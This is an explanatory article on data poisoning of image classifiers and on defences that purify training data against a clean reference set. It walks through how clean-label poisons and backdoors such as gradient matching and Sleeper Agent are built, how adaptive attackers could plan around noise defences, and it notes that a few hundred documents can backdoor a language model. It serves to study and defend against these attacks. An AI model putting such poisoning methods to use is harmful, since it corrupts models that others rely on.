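# Purifying manipulated training data by matching it to a small clean reference set

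## Untrusted training data and the three responses to it

Data purification is a defence against tampering with a machine-learning model's training data. Before training, whoever prepares the data alters the inputs that might have been manipulated but keeps them in the training set, so that the model learns its task without learning what the manipulator planted. One method of deciding what to alter, from December 2023, starts with a small part of the data that seems mostly clean, called the reference set. It then changes all the remaining data, called the untrusted set, until the two sets are statistically similar.

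Most of this work concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "fish". Training on labelled examples adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. More examples usually make a better classifier, and the cheapest source is the web, where nobody has checked who posted each image.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out how easily an outsider could get altered pictures into such a collection. Many large datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. When the domain name behind an address expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture. A buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images.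 Earlier experiments had planted certain errors with a tenth of that share. Carlini's group knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind, and six of the ten datasets they examined have since adopted the integrity checks they recommended.

Attackers have targeted systems that keep learning from what users send them. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails. It also describes how someone fed near-copies of a ransomware program to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal until it misclassified the whole family. Language models are also vulnerable. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that researchers at Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute needed no more than 250 tampered documents to plant a hidden behaviour in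 one.

### From upload to trained model

*Mendata* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2023), which introduced matching to a reference set, divides the work among three parties. The data contributor supplies examples and may have altered them. The data curator gathers examples from many contributors, labels them where necessary and purifies them. The model trainer runs a learning algorithm on whatever the curator delivers. One company can be both curator and trainer, but some firms only prepare data, and a curator who sells a dataset has no say in how the buyer trains on it.

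Suppose a contributor wants a classifier to label one particular photograph of a fish "dog". The contributor takes an ordinary picture of a dog, changes its pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, and posts it on a web page. The curator's crawler collects the picture, and an annotator correctly labels it "dog". The trainer adds it to the rest of the training data, and the resulting classifier labels the fish photograph "dog", even though the contributor never altered that photograph.

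The trick depends on the feature extractor, a pretrained network that turns an image into a vector of numbers summarising its content. Trainers often reuse such a network and fit only a last layer, which draws a boundary between the "dog" vectors and the "fish" vectors. The altered picture still looks like a dog, but its vector is close to that of the chosen fish. When training moves the boundary to put the altered picture on the dog side, the fish ends up on that side too and is classified as a dog.

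Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, ran this experiment 1,099 times, each time with a different test image as the target and a single altered picture among 1,801 training examples. The attack worked every time. Accuracy on the test images started at 99.5% and fell by an average of only 0.2%, so a trainer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

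The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the feature extractor and knew it would stay fixed. The last layer also had more adjustable weights than there were training examples, so it could fit every example, including the altered dog. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a network, their attack needed about 50 altered pictures and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

### Hidden properties, hostile and protective

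The misread fish is an example of a hidden property, which is a behaviour or statistical bias that a contributor's alterations cause in the trained model. In this case, it changes the model's answer for one chosen image and barely affects its answers for other images.

A backdoor makes the model give an output of the attacker's choosing on any input that contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. BadNets, the 2017 work that NIST credits with the first such attack, pasted a small patch onto some training images and relabelled them as a target class. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition, so an attacker can wear the trigger in person.

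A hidden alteration to training data can also serve as a tracing mark, which lets the data's owner find out whether somebody trained on it. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) altered images imperceptibly, without changing their labels, so that any model trained on them would carry a faint bias that a statistical test can detect. With only 1% of the training images marked, the test gave a p-value of about 0.0001, meaning that a model that had never seen the marked images would show a bias this strong about once in ten thousand cases. The marks changed the model's accuracy by no more than 0.1%.

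None of these properties shows up in ordinary testing. Cruder poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything, usually causes a noticeable drop in accuracy. Researchers need another measure for the subtler kind, and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) argues for reporting the attack success rate alongside accuracy on clean test data. The attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs that the trained model classifies as the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, the experimenter adds the trigger to many test images and counts the successes. When the attack targets a single chosen image, each trained model gives only one success or failure, so the experimenter repeats the whole procedure with new targets and reports, for example, 17 successes in 20 trials.

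The planted error and the backdoor are normally attacks, and few people would object to a curator who removes them. The tracing mark, however, normally protects somebody. *SoK* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for auditing the use of datasets, describes how the company Clearview AI collected over three billion images from public sources and built a face-recognition system that could identify people without their knowledge or consent. Someone whose photographs ended up in such a system would want evidence of it, but a curator who purifies the photographs before training destroys the tracing marks that would provide it, using the same procedure that removes a poison. Huang and colleagues present their method as a defence where it removes poisons and as an attack where it removes tracing marks.

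Removal may also be unlawful in some cases, though this is unsettled. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) discuss a method for undoing Glaze, a tool that alters artworks so that image generators learn the wrong style from them. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, they ask whether using such a method violates section 1201 of US copyright law, which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to a work, but they leave the question open. Section 1201 seems even harder to apply to a tracing mark, which records use without restricting it.

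The technique also doesn't show who is in the wrong. Du and colleagues describe owners who plant backdoors in their own datasets to prove ownership. *Nightshade* (2023) proposes poisoning image generators to deter companies that ignore an artist's refusal. By contrast, TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* reports on people who want to post misleading material to make chatbots less useful to everyone. Whether a curator may remove an alteration depends on who had a right to the data, and the curator can't determine that from the pixels.

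### Who controls the labels

BadNets was a dirty-label manipulation, meaning the attackers changed the labels as well as the images. That control makes the attack easy. To make a classifier call a certain fish a dog, the attacker can submit pictures of the fish labeled "dog". But anyone who looks at the pictures will see the mistake, and contributors often can't choose the labels because someone else assigns them. Huang and colleagues point out that the same photograph of a face might be labeled with the person's name in one project and "happy" in another. In malware detection, attackers can submit files to a scanning platform, but antivirus software labels them.

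A curator who assigns the labels mainly faces clean-label manipulation, in which a contributor slightly alters the inputs but their labels stay correct. The assumption that the curator controls the labels is weaker for captioned images from the web, because whoever wrote the original page also wrote the caption. Someone who later buys the page's expired domain can change the image but not the caption, which is already fixed in the dataset's index.

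An attacker who doesn't change the labels typically has to alter more examples, according to NIST, and these clean-label backdoors can fail altogether. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, wanted to test their detector only against backdoors that worked on more than 80% of triggered images, so they dropped three of the four clean-label attacks on two of their three datasets.

Small alterations help the attacker avoid detection. A perturbation bound ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255, usually limits the alteration. If δ is the list of changes to one image, the condition is |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i. Huang and colleagues let their attacker use ε = 16, so a pixel value of 120 can become anything between 104 and 136. Shafahi and colleagues got the same perfect score against a fixed feature extractor with changes of at most 2.

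People are bad at spotting poisoned images. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images poisoned by 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that left the labels intact. Checking labels against images doesn't catch these poisons either, because the labels are correct. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) concludes that defences must instead work on the feature vectors or the course of training.

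### Prevention, detection and purification

Prevention leaves the data alone and changes the training algorithm to keep manipulated data from affecting the model. A trainer can split the data into separate portions, train a model on each and combine their predictions by voting, so that a few altered examples corrupt only a few votes. Another method adds random noise to each update of the weights, which limits how much any single example can influence the model. Huang and colleagues object that such methods tolerate only a tiny fraction of manipulated examples and often reduce accuracy. Curators who sell data face a more basic obstacle because somebody else runs the training.

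In detection, the curator tries to tell altered training examples from clean ones and discards the suspects. The risk is discarding too much. Han and colleagues found an extreme case in which the only rival method that suppressed backdoors significantly better than their own discarded so much data that the resulting classifier was right less than half the time.

Purification also works on the data, but the curator alters suspect images and keeps them. The model still learns something from a clean image that was flagged by mistake, and it may also learn from a manipulated one once the manipulation is gone. In 2023, Huang and colleagues knew of only one earlier method for purifying training data. That method, from *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022), adds as much noise to each image as it can without substantially changing the model's predictions.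 Later methods include *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025), which passes every image through a network that redraws it.

The three responses can overlap. Liu and colleagues also add fresh random noise at every training step, and Huang and colleagues classify that full version of the method as prevention. A curator can also combine responses by using the examples a detector rates most likely to be clean as the reference set, then purifying the rest.

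Detection has improved since 2023, which weakens part of the argument for purification. Using 30 trusted images per class, Yang and colleagues caught on average more than 99.5% of backdoored examples on each of three standard datasets and wrongly flagged under 2% of the clean ones. After they removed the flagged images and retrained, accuracy came within 0.3 percentage points of the result with perfect removal, which leaves little for purification to recover. But their method looks for a backdoor aimed at a single class, and it relies on many altered images shifting the feature vectors in a common direction. It isn't designed for attacks that plant an error for one photograph or spread a mark over every class.

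Huang and colleagues set three goals for purification, two of which conflict. The property goal is that a model trained on the purified data must not have the hidden property, and the utility goal is that the same model should be as accurate as possible. Replacing every suspect image with random noise would remove any manipulation but also everything worth learning from those images, while leaving them unchanged would keep both.

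The generality goal requires the method to work without knowing how or why the contributor altered the data. This is reasonable because a curator seldom knows either, but a method that ignores the contributor's purpose will remove an owner's tracing mark as readily as a backdoor. The method also needs some assumption about the attack. NIST cites a result that, without one, a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data. Huang and colleagues assume that the reference set contains a much smaller fraction of manipulated inputs than the data as a whole.

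## How correctly labelled images can carry a poison, and why noise can break it

The altered dog picture worked because the trainer kept the feature extractor fixed, so the contributor could work out the picture's vector in advance. If the trainer instead starts from random weights and trains every layer, the vectors change throughout training, and the contributor has to alter the images without knowing what the finished network will be like.

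### A problem inside a problem

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes a security system that classifies pictures of luggage. An attacker wants it to classify one particular bag as safe. The attacker can slightly alter a small share of the training images, usually under 1%, but can't change any labels, and the picture of the bag is not in the training set. After training, the system behaves normally until it sees that bag, which it classifies as safe.

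In symbols, let xᵢ be a training image, yᵢ its correct label and θ the network's weights. The loss ℓ(x, y; θ) is a number that grows as the network gives label y less probability for image x. The contributor adds a change δᵢ to some of the images. Training then looks for the weights with the smallest total loss on the altered data:

θ(δ) = the θ that minimises Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

The contributor wants those weights to give the target image x* the wrong label y′, and so chooses the changes δ that

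minimise ℓ(x*, y′; θ(δ))

where each δᵢ stays within the perturbation bound ε and is zero for every image outside the contributor's control.

This is called a bilevel problem because one minimisation contains the solution of another. The trainer solves the inner problem without knowing that the outer one exists. To solve the outer problem exactly, the contributor would have to trace the effect of every pixel change through the entire training run, which is infeasible for a deep network. MetaPoison, an earlier attack, traced these effects through only a few training steps, but did so for 24 networks. Geiping and colleagues report that it took as much computation as 8,893 epochs, or full passes through the training data.

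### Imitating a gradient

Their own attack, gradient matching, is far cheaper. Networks learn by gradient descent: at each step the training algorithm computes the gradient, which records how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. If the contributor could put the bag into the training set with the label "safe", its gradient would pull the weights towards the error. That isn't possible here, but the contributor can alter P other images until their average gradient resembles the one the mislabelled bag would have produced:

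∇ℓ(x*, y′; θ) ≈ (1/P) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

A training step that lowers the loss on these correctly labelled pictures then also makes the network more likely to call the bag safe.

The approximation would have to hold for all the weights the network passes through during training, and the contributor can't see those. Geiping and colleagues instead match only the gradient's direction, on a single network they have already trained. They prove that the loss for the wrong label falls at every step if the directions stay partly aligned and the steps are small enough. Nothing guarantees the alignment, so they measured it. It stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but soon turned negative in a clean run.

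Most of their tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They altered 1% of the pictures with ε = 16 and trained 18-layer networks from scratch, and 90% of the attacks succeeded. When they replaced gradient matching with the feature-collision objective of Shafahi and colleagues, which had worked so well against a fixed extractor, 1.25% succeeded. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures, altering 0.05% of the data with ε = 8 gave an 80% success rate, and making the poisons took less than four hours on a graphics processor.

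The attack's success depends a good deal on whether the attacker guesses which network design the trainer uses. In a benchmark with ε = 8, poisons made on the 18-layer design worked 45% of the time against that design but only 8% of the time against an older one called VGG11. Poisons made on a mixture of designs worked against VGG11 35% of the time.

The same idea can plant a backdoor. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) alters training images so that their gradient imitates the average gradient of many pictures from one class, say dogs, that carry a small colourful patch and the wrong label "cat". The altered images are ordinary cat pictures with slight changes, and none contains the patch, so searching the data for the patch finds nothing. With 1% of CIFAR-10 altered, the trained networks put 85% of patched test images into the wrong class, while accuracy on normal images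 barely changed. With only 50 altered images, the attack worked on 25% of patched test images.

Other attacks still manipulate feature vectors and are suited to trainers who reuse a pretrained network. A poison that is near the target in one extractor's feature space may be far from it in another's. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) therefore spreads several poisons around the target so that the average of their feature vectors falls on the target's. If a linear last layer assigns all the poisons to one class, it also assigns every point between them to that class, including the target. The attack is usually weaker when the trainer trains every layer, but the paper cites a benchmark on a larger set of small images in which it succeeded 44% of the time, more often than gradient matching.

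### Why a small further change spoils a poison

A contributor who poisons pictures by gradient matching must change a picture's gradient a lot while changing its pixels very little. Liu and colleagues observed in 2022 that this is possible only where the loss changes sharply near the picture. They plotted the mismatch between the gradients against the alteration and found the good matches in narrow valleys. Some pictures had no such valley within the allowed range of pixel changes and could not become effective poisons.

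They also found that the training loss was much higher at an effective poison than at the clean picture beside it. Training lowers high losses, and here it can do so only by fitting the contributor's alteration, which is how the error gets into the network. But because the poison has to sit in such a small region, a little more noise easily moves it out, and its gradient then no longer resembles the one it was meant to imitate.

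Geiping and colleagues had already seen a similar effect from data augmentation, the random cropping, shifting and flipping that most people apply to images during training. Augmentation cut the success rate from 100% to 32.5% for poisons made without accounting for it.

Whether every poison must be fragile is less certain. Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from the attacks that existed in 2022, and those may be poor ones. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) tested a defence that is mathematically guaranteed only against pixel changes of up to about 2, yet it largely stopped attacks that used changes of up to 16. They concluded that current attacks don't make full use of the pixel changes available to them.

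*Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer attack whose poisons still work when the network's weights differ somewhat from those the attacker expected. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, this raised the success rate of gradient matching from 35% to 48%. However, a poison that tolerates changes to the weights may still fail when its pixels change.

### Friendly Noise

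If poisons are fragile, the obvious defence is to add noise to everything, but noise also damages what the network is supposed to learn. Friendly Noise, which Liu and colleagues built on their observation, turns that trade-off into a formula. For each picture xᵢ it finds the noise νᵢ that

minimises KL( f(xᵢ + νᵢ) ‖ f(xᵢ) ) − λ‖νᵢ‖

where no entry of νᵢ may exceed a limit ζ. Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the possible labels. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one such list is from another and is zero when they are identical. The second term rewards large noise, and λ sets how much that reward counts. In practice the noise piles up in parts of the picture where the exact pixel values hardly affect the prediction, and leaves the sensitive parts almost untouched.

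This calculation needs a network that already makes sensible predictions but hasn't yet learned the poison. Liu and colleagues found that about five epochs of training was a workable compromise. Huang and colleagues object that this network has still trained on manipulated data and differs from the one later trained on the purified pictures, which they say worsens the trade-off between accuracy and removing the poison. Stopping after five epochs limits the poison's influence on the network's predictions but can't rule it out.

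A poison may also lie in the sensitive parts of a picture, which the friendly noise leaves alone. The full defence also adds fresh random noise, which changes those parts too. In one version, called Bernoulli noise, each pixel value goes up or down by 16 at random, which is also the most the friendly noise can change a value.

Liu and colleagues tested the Bernoulli version on CIFAR-10 against attacks that altered 1% of the pictures with ε = 16:

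| Attack | What the trainer trains | Attack success, undefended → defended | Accuracy, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | All layers | 75% → 0% | 93.5% → 91.5% |
| Sleeper Agent | All layers | 92% → 31% | 93.4% → 91.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% → 35% | 92.1% → 79.4% |
| Feature collision | Last layer only | 100% → 30% | 92.1% → 79.1% |

The first row is the main result. Training with the defence took 37 minutes, while the closest rival, which trains the network on freshly made poisons, took four and a half hours. Noise computed on a smaller network, which needs less compute, worked just as well. The defence did much worse with a fixed extractor, where it lowered accuracy by about 13 points and still let about a third of the attacks through.

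The gradient-matching figure comes from 20 poisoned datasets, so each successful attack changes it by 5 percentage points, and small differences between versions are weak evidence about which component stops the attacks. Friendly noise, the optimised component, let two of the 20 attacks through when used alone with its limit doubled to 32. Random noise alone, drawn uniformly between −32 and 32, stopped all 20 and left accuracy at 91.6%, which is no worse than the full defence. Friendly noise did help when combined with Bernoulli or Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, either of which lowered accuracy to about 89% when used alone. But these results don't show that a curator who can use uniform noise also needs friendly noise.

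Hong and colleagues later re-tested the full defence with 100 runs per attack. Against it, gradient matching succeeded 8% of the time, Sleeper Agent 14% and Bullseye Polytope 10%. Accuracy was 87% to 90%, compared with 92% to 94% for undefended networks. The defence therefore also worked when another group tested it, though against gradient matching it stopped fewer attacks and lost more accuracy than the original figures suggested. Against Bullseye Polytope it did far better than in the original tests, which suggests that the details of training matter a great deal.

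### A contributor who expects the noise

An adaptive contributor knows the purification method and plans the alteration around it. Liu and colleagues accept that such a person could allow for the friendly noise, since anyone can run the same optimisation. They argue that the random noise is harder to allow for, because the contributor would have to take every possible pattern into account. Bernoulli noise on p pixels has 2ᵖ possible patterns, which is an enormous number even for a small CIFAR-10 image.

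The count is correct, but it's a poor measure of the attack's difficulty. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of attacks on finished networks, explains that an attacker facing random transformations can draw a few at each step, average the resulting gradients and follow the average. The number of draws needed depends on how much the gradients vary from one draw to the next, so it doesn't have to grow with the number of possible transformations. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that an exponentially large space of random choices may not make an attack exponentially harder. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) found that most defences that randomly transform a network's inputs were weaker than people had thought.

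These three works deal with attackers who alter an input to a trained network. A poisoner has a harder task, because they must settle on the altered images before training starts. But sampling has worked for poisoners too. Augmentation had cut the success rate of Geiping and colleagues' poisons to 32.5%, but it rose back to 91% when they included random crops and flips while making the poisons.

Pixel noise might be harder to plan for than crops. Averaging helps a contributor find an alteration that survives the noise only if one exists, and there may be none when the noise is as large as the permitted alteration. Liu and colleagues tested this with Sleeper Agent on 24 poisoned datasets. The ordinary attack succeeded against the defence 21.5% of the time. Poisons made with sampled Bernoulli noise succeeded 31.1% of the time, and those that also allowed for friendly noise succeeded 30.5% of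 the time. Since the error margins were between 8 and 10 points, Liu and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot succeed.

That claim is too strong. Sampling did fail to bring the attack back to the roughly 80% it achieved against undefended networks, a real contrast with the crops and flips. But the margin of error on the difference between the ordinary and adapted attacks is about 13 points, so a true gain of 20 points would fit the data about as well as no gain. The ordinary attack also reached 31% in the separate runs shown in the table, so the apparent rise could be chance.

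*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends confirming that the adapted attack works against fixed random noise before letting the noise vary. If the attack fails even against fixed noise, the problem is probably the attack. Liu and colleagues' adaptive comparison goes straight from no defence to the full one, which makes the result harder to interpret. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) advises designers to avoid randomness wherever they can, partly because it makes defences harder to test.

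Hong and colleagues still listed adaptive attacks on Friendly Noise as future work in 2024. Meanwhile, *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) uses an image generator to produce starting pictures that are already close to effective poisons, and these make stronger attacks than randomly chosen photographs. Poisons that start this close to being effective might depend less on a narrow region of high loss, in which case noise would do less to stop them.

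## The reference set and the filters that produce it

Friendly Noise alters every training picture and needs no examples known to be clean. Matching depends on a reference set, whose pictures go into training unaltered. A poisoned picture in the set therefore reaches the model intact and also becomes part of the standard that the other pictures are matched to.

Huang and colleagues allow some altered inputs in the reference set, as long as the share is much smaller than in the data as a whole. They argue that a model trained only on such a set would be unlikely to acquire the hidden property, so data that resembles the set should also be unlikely to cause it. They don't say how much smaller the share has to be.

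### How many poisons stay in

Two numbers describe the quality of a reference set. Precision, q, is the share of the set that is unaltered. Recall, r, is the share of all the unaltered data that the set contains. If the whole collection holds C unaltered inputs, the reference set holds rC of them, and

altered inputs in the reference set = rC(1 − q)/q

In the main poisoning test by Huang and colleagues, 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures are poisoned, so C is 49,500. At precision 0.991 and recall 0.3, the reference set has 14,850 clean pictures and about 134 poisons. Lowering recall to 0.1 at the same precision leaves about 44 poisons, because the whole set is smaller. Raising precision to 0.998 with recall still at 0.3 leaves about 29.

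A precision of 0.991 is hardly better than having no filter, because 99% of the data is already clean. Picking pictures at random gives a precision of about 0.99, so a random selection containing 14,850 clean pictures would also contain about 150 poisons. The filter keeps out only 16 of those at a precision of 0.991, compared with about 120 at 0.998.

Precision therefore has to be judged against the share of clean data in the whole collection. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) divide the share of poisons in the selected set by the share that random selection would give. That ratio is 90% for a precision of 0.991 and 20% for 0.998. A ratio above 100% means the selection is worse than random.

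How much contamination a defence can stand depends on how it uses the clean set. Zeng and colleagues took five defences that rely on one and slipped in some bad examples:

| Defence | Purpose | Bad examples in the set | Result, pure set → contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Find poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Poisons caught: 99.95% → 3.11% |
| MNTD | Recognise backdoored networks | 10 of 1,000 | Detection score (guessing gives 50%): 99.9% → 62.8% |
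| Neural Cleanse | Remove a backdoor from a network | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success: 18.8% → 62.7% |
| I-BAU | Remove a backdoor from a network | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success: 12.6% → 81.8% |
| MW-Net | Train despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Accuracy: 91.2% → 81.8% |

One bad picture in a hundred made the frequency detector useless. Matching should be less fragile because it compares averages over the whole set, and Huang and colleagues tested it with impure sets. But the table is a good reason not to assume that a defence tolerates impure data when its designers tested it only with pure data.

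### Collecting a trusted set

The simplest way to get a clean reference set is to control its source, for instance by having the curator's own employees take the photographs. The set need not be large. *LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) uses 10,000 clean images and puts the price of such data at $12 per thousand on a crowdsourcing platform.

However, the price list they cite is for labelling. Paying someone to label a picture from the web establishes what it shows, but not whether anyone has altered its pixels. Nor can inspection replace knowing where the picture came from. The 48 professional annotators Zeng and colleagues recruited were little better than chance at spotting correctly labelled poisons. They did far better on poisons with wrong labels, but still missed about a tenth of them, and they also flagged 9% of the clean images.

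A set gathered separately may also differ from the web data in ways unrelated to tampering, such as cameras, lighting or choice of subjects. Matching would treat these differences as something to correct. Huang and colleagues simulate a trusted source by setting the precision to 1.0, but they draw the clean pictures at random from the same dataset as the rest, so their experiments don't test the effect of such differences.

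Automatic selection largely avoids it, because the reference pictures come from the collected data. Clean pictures are hard to find there, though, because the poisons are mixed in with them.

### Selecting by nearest neighbours

An older filter keeps an image if its label agrees with the majority of its nearest neighbours in feature space. Huang and colleagues adapted it to pick only the images it is surest about, and call the result k-NN(κ). It works as follows:

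1. The curator runs every image through a feature extractor to get its vector.
2. For each image, the curator finds the k images with the closest vectors. The experiments set k to the number of training images per class, which is 5,000 for CIFAR-10.
3. Each image gets a score for how strongly its neighbours support its label. In the usual version of the method, this is the share of the k neighbours that have the same label.
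4. The κ highest-scoring images in each class become the reference set, and all other images are untrusted.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 500 gradient-matching poisons aimed at a single test image. The numbers of poisons are calculated from the reported precision. The last two columns describe networks trained only on the selected pictures.

| κ | Pictures selected | Precision | Poisons among them | Poisons expected at random | Accuracy | Attacks that succeeded |
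|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5,000 | 98.30% | 85 | 50 | 51.7% | 1 of 20 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 98.50% | 150 | 100 | 66.5% | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 98.72% | 256 | 200 | 77.8% | 0 of 20 |
| 3,000 | 30,000 | 98.88% | 336 | 300 | 84.4% | 1 of 20 |
| 4,000 | 40,000 | 98.99% | 404 | 400 | 88.8% | 3 of 20 |

The filter never beat random selection, and it did worst on the pictures it ranked highest. Its top 5,000 contained 70% more poisons than a random selection would have. The filter favors pictures that are typical of their class, and a gradient-matching poison can look typical because it has the right label and only slightly altered pixels.

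The problem is worse than the overall precision suggests, because all the poisons belong to one class. In CIFAR-10, they make up 10% of that class but 17% (85 of 500) of the pictures that k-NN(500) selects from it. In a second test, on 50 classes of the TinyImageNet dataset, the 250 poisons made up half of their class. With κ = 50, the precision was 98.2%, so about 45 of the 2,500 selected pictures were poisons. Only 50 of the selected pictures came from the poisoned class, so roughly nine in ten of its reference pictures were poisons.

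The same filter did better on other manipulations. Against a backdoor on CIFAR-10, it reached 99.4% precision with κ = 500, leaving about 29 poisons where random selection would leave 50. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, a tenth of the pictures carried tracing marks, and the filter reached 97.75% precision, compared with 90% for random selection. A curator who doesn't know what kind of manipulation to expect can't tell whether k-NN(κ) is removing manipulated images or concentrating them.

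### Selecting by splitting the data

Other simple filters are just as erratic. Zeng and colleagues tried five on CIFAR-10, including distance from the average picture of a class and how quickly a network learns each example. In one test, they planted a clean-label backdoor called Narcissus in 10% of the dog pictures. The 100 dog pictures that one filter chose as most likely to be clean were all poisoned.

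Their own method, Meta-Sift, is based on the idea that a model trained only on clean data will predict poisoned examples badly. It therefore looks for the division of the data in which a model trained on one part does worst on the other. If B is the part used for training and L is the loss, the aim is to choose B to

maximise Σ L(θ(B), z) over all examples z outside B

where θ(B) are the weights that minimise the total loss on B. The part B must contain at least half the data, with the same number of examples from each class. Because poisons are assumed to be the minority, B should be the clean side.

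Trying every division is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly it belongs in B. A small second network computes the weight from the example's current loss. After one ordinary pass through the data, the algorithm trains both networks together in a second pass. For each batch, it takes a trial training step with the current weights, adjusts the weighting network according to the resulting losses, and repeats the training step with the new weights. The curator repeats this whole process several times from different random starts, scores randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of each picture, and averages the scores. The highest-scoring examples in each class form the reference set.

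On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues used Meta-Sift to select 1,000 pictures under each of 12 attacks and found no poison in any of the selections. They also found none in selections from three ten-class parts of ImageNet. Selection took around 500 seconds on CIFAR-10, while training alone took 5,411 seconds for the network that some rival methods need. The selected pictures also worked as a substitute for a trusted set. I-BAU reduced the success rate of one backdoor to 10.7% with the selected pictures, compared with 12.6% with pictures known to be clean and 96.6% with randomly chosen ones.

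This is much better than k-NN(κ), but the two methods were tested on different attacks. The 12 used to test Meta-Sift include the feature collisions of Shafahi and colleagues and several backdoors, but not gradient matching, the attack that got past k-NN(κ). Meta-Sift might still catch gradient matching, since it looks for high loss, and Liu and colleagues found that effective gradient-matching poisons have unusually high loss. But the assumption that poisons are a minority in each class could fail, because they made up exactly half of one class in the TinyImageNet test.

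Meta-Sift also can't reliably identify much of the clean data. On a set of traffic-sign pictures, its selections stayed highly precise up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the total. Beyond that, precision depended on the attack. That is plenty for most defences that need a clean set, but Zeng and colleagues say it is too little to train a good model.

### Training on the selected data alone

A curator who has a reference set could discard the rest of the data, which is called filtering, but this lowers accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that networks trained on a randomly chosen, fully clean tenth of CIFAR-10 were right about 56% of the time, compared with about 92% for networks trained on everything, poisons included. With a fortieth of the data, accuracy was 31%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 27% with a tenth of the data and 71% with the full set.

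Part of that loss probably comes from the training schedule. Every network trained for 40 passes through its data, so one with a tenth of the pictures also got a tenth of the training steps. The results were also uneven, with 30% of the data, all clean, giving slightly lower accuracy than 20%. Adjusting the schedule might recover some accuracy, but it probably wouldn't close a gap of 36 points.

Choosing the most typical pictures also has a drawback. Training on the 5,000 that k-NN(500) picked gave 51.7% accuracy, several points below training on a random 5,000, presumably because a network learns little about a class's unusual pictures from those that look like most of the class. A reference set of this kind may have a similar drawback for matching, since it covers a narrow range of clean data.

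Filtering stopped most of the attacks. Without a defence, 17 of 20 succeeded, but at most three did after training on the k-NN(κ) selections. A single success means little, because a network trained on a tenth of the data with no poisons also produced one in 20, as one would expect from a classifier that gets 44% of its answers wrong. The network trained on 30,000 pictures is more surprising, since its training data included 336 of the 500 poisons and it misclassified the target only once. Precision is evidently an incomplete guide to the danger, and it may matter which poisons remain as well as how many.

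The large loss of accuracy comes from keeping only a small selection of the data. A filter that discarded only the poisoned examples would lose almost no accuracy, and several methods use a separate clean set to approximate such a filter.

### Scoring examples against a clean set

LAVA scores each training example by its effect on the distance between the training data and a clean set. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that the points of one distribution must be moved to turn it into the other. Finding the cheapest way of moving them is called optimal transport. In ordinary feature space this would ignore labels, so Just and colleagues use a cost with two parts:

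cost of moving (x, y) to (x′, y′) = d(x, x′) + c·W(y, y′)

Here d is the distance between the two images' features, W(y, y′) is the Wasserstein distance between all the training images labelled y and all the clean images labelled y′, and c sets how much the labels count. A picture of a ship labelled "airplane" is then far from every clean image, because its features differ from those of the clean airplanes and its label is far from that of the clean ships.

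Any solver that finds the cheapest plan also produces a number fᵢ for each training example, which measures how the total cost would change if that example counted for a little more. LAVA's score is

sᵢ = fᵢ − (average of f over all the other training examples)

A positive score means that giving the example more weight would push the training data further from the clean set. The curator removes the examples with the highest scores. The curator doesn't have to train a model on the suspect data, and the scores require no extra computation once the distance is known. Just and colleagues also prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a model's loss on the clean data can't exceed its training loss by more than a multiple of this distance plus an error term. This justifies using the distance as a rough measure of how useful the data is, but a small distance doesn't rule out an error planted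 for one image.

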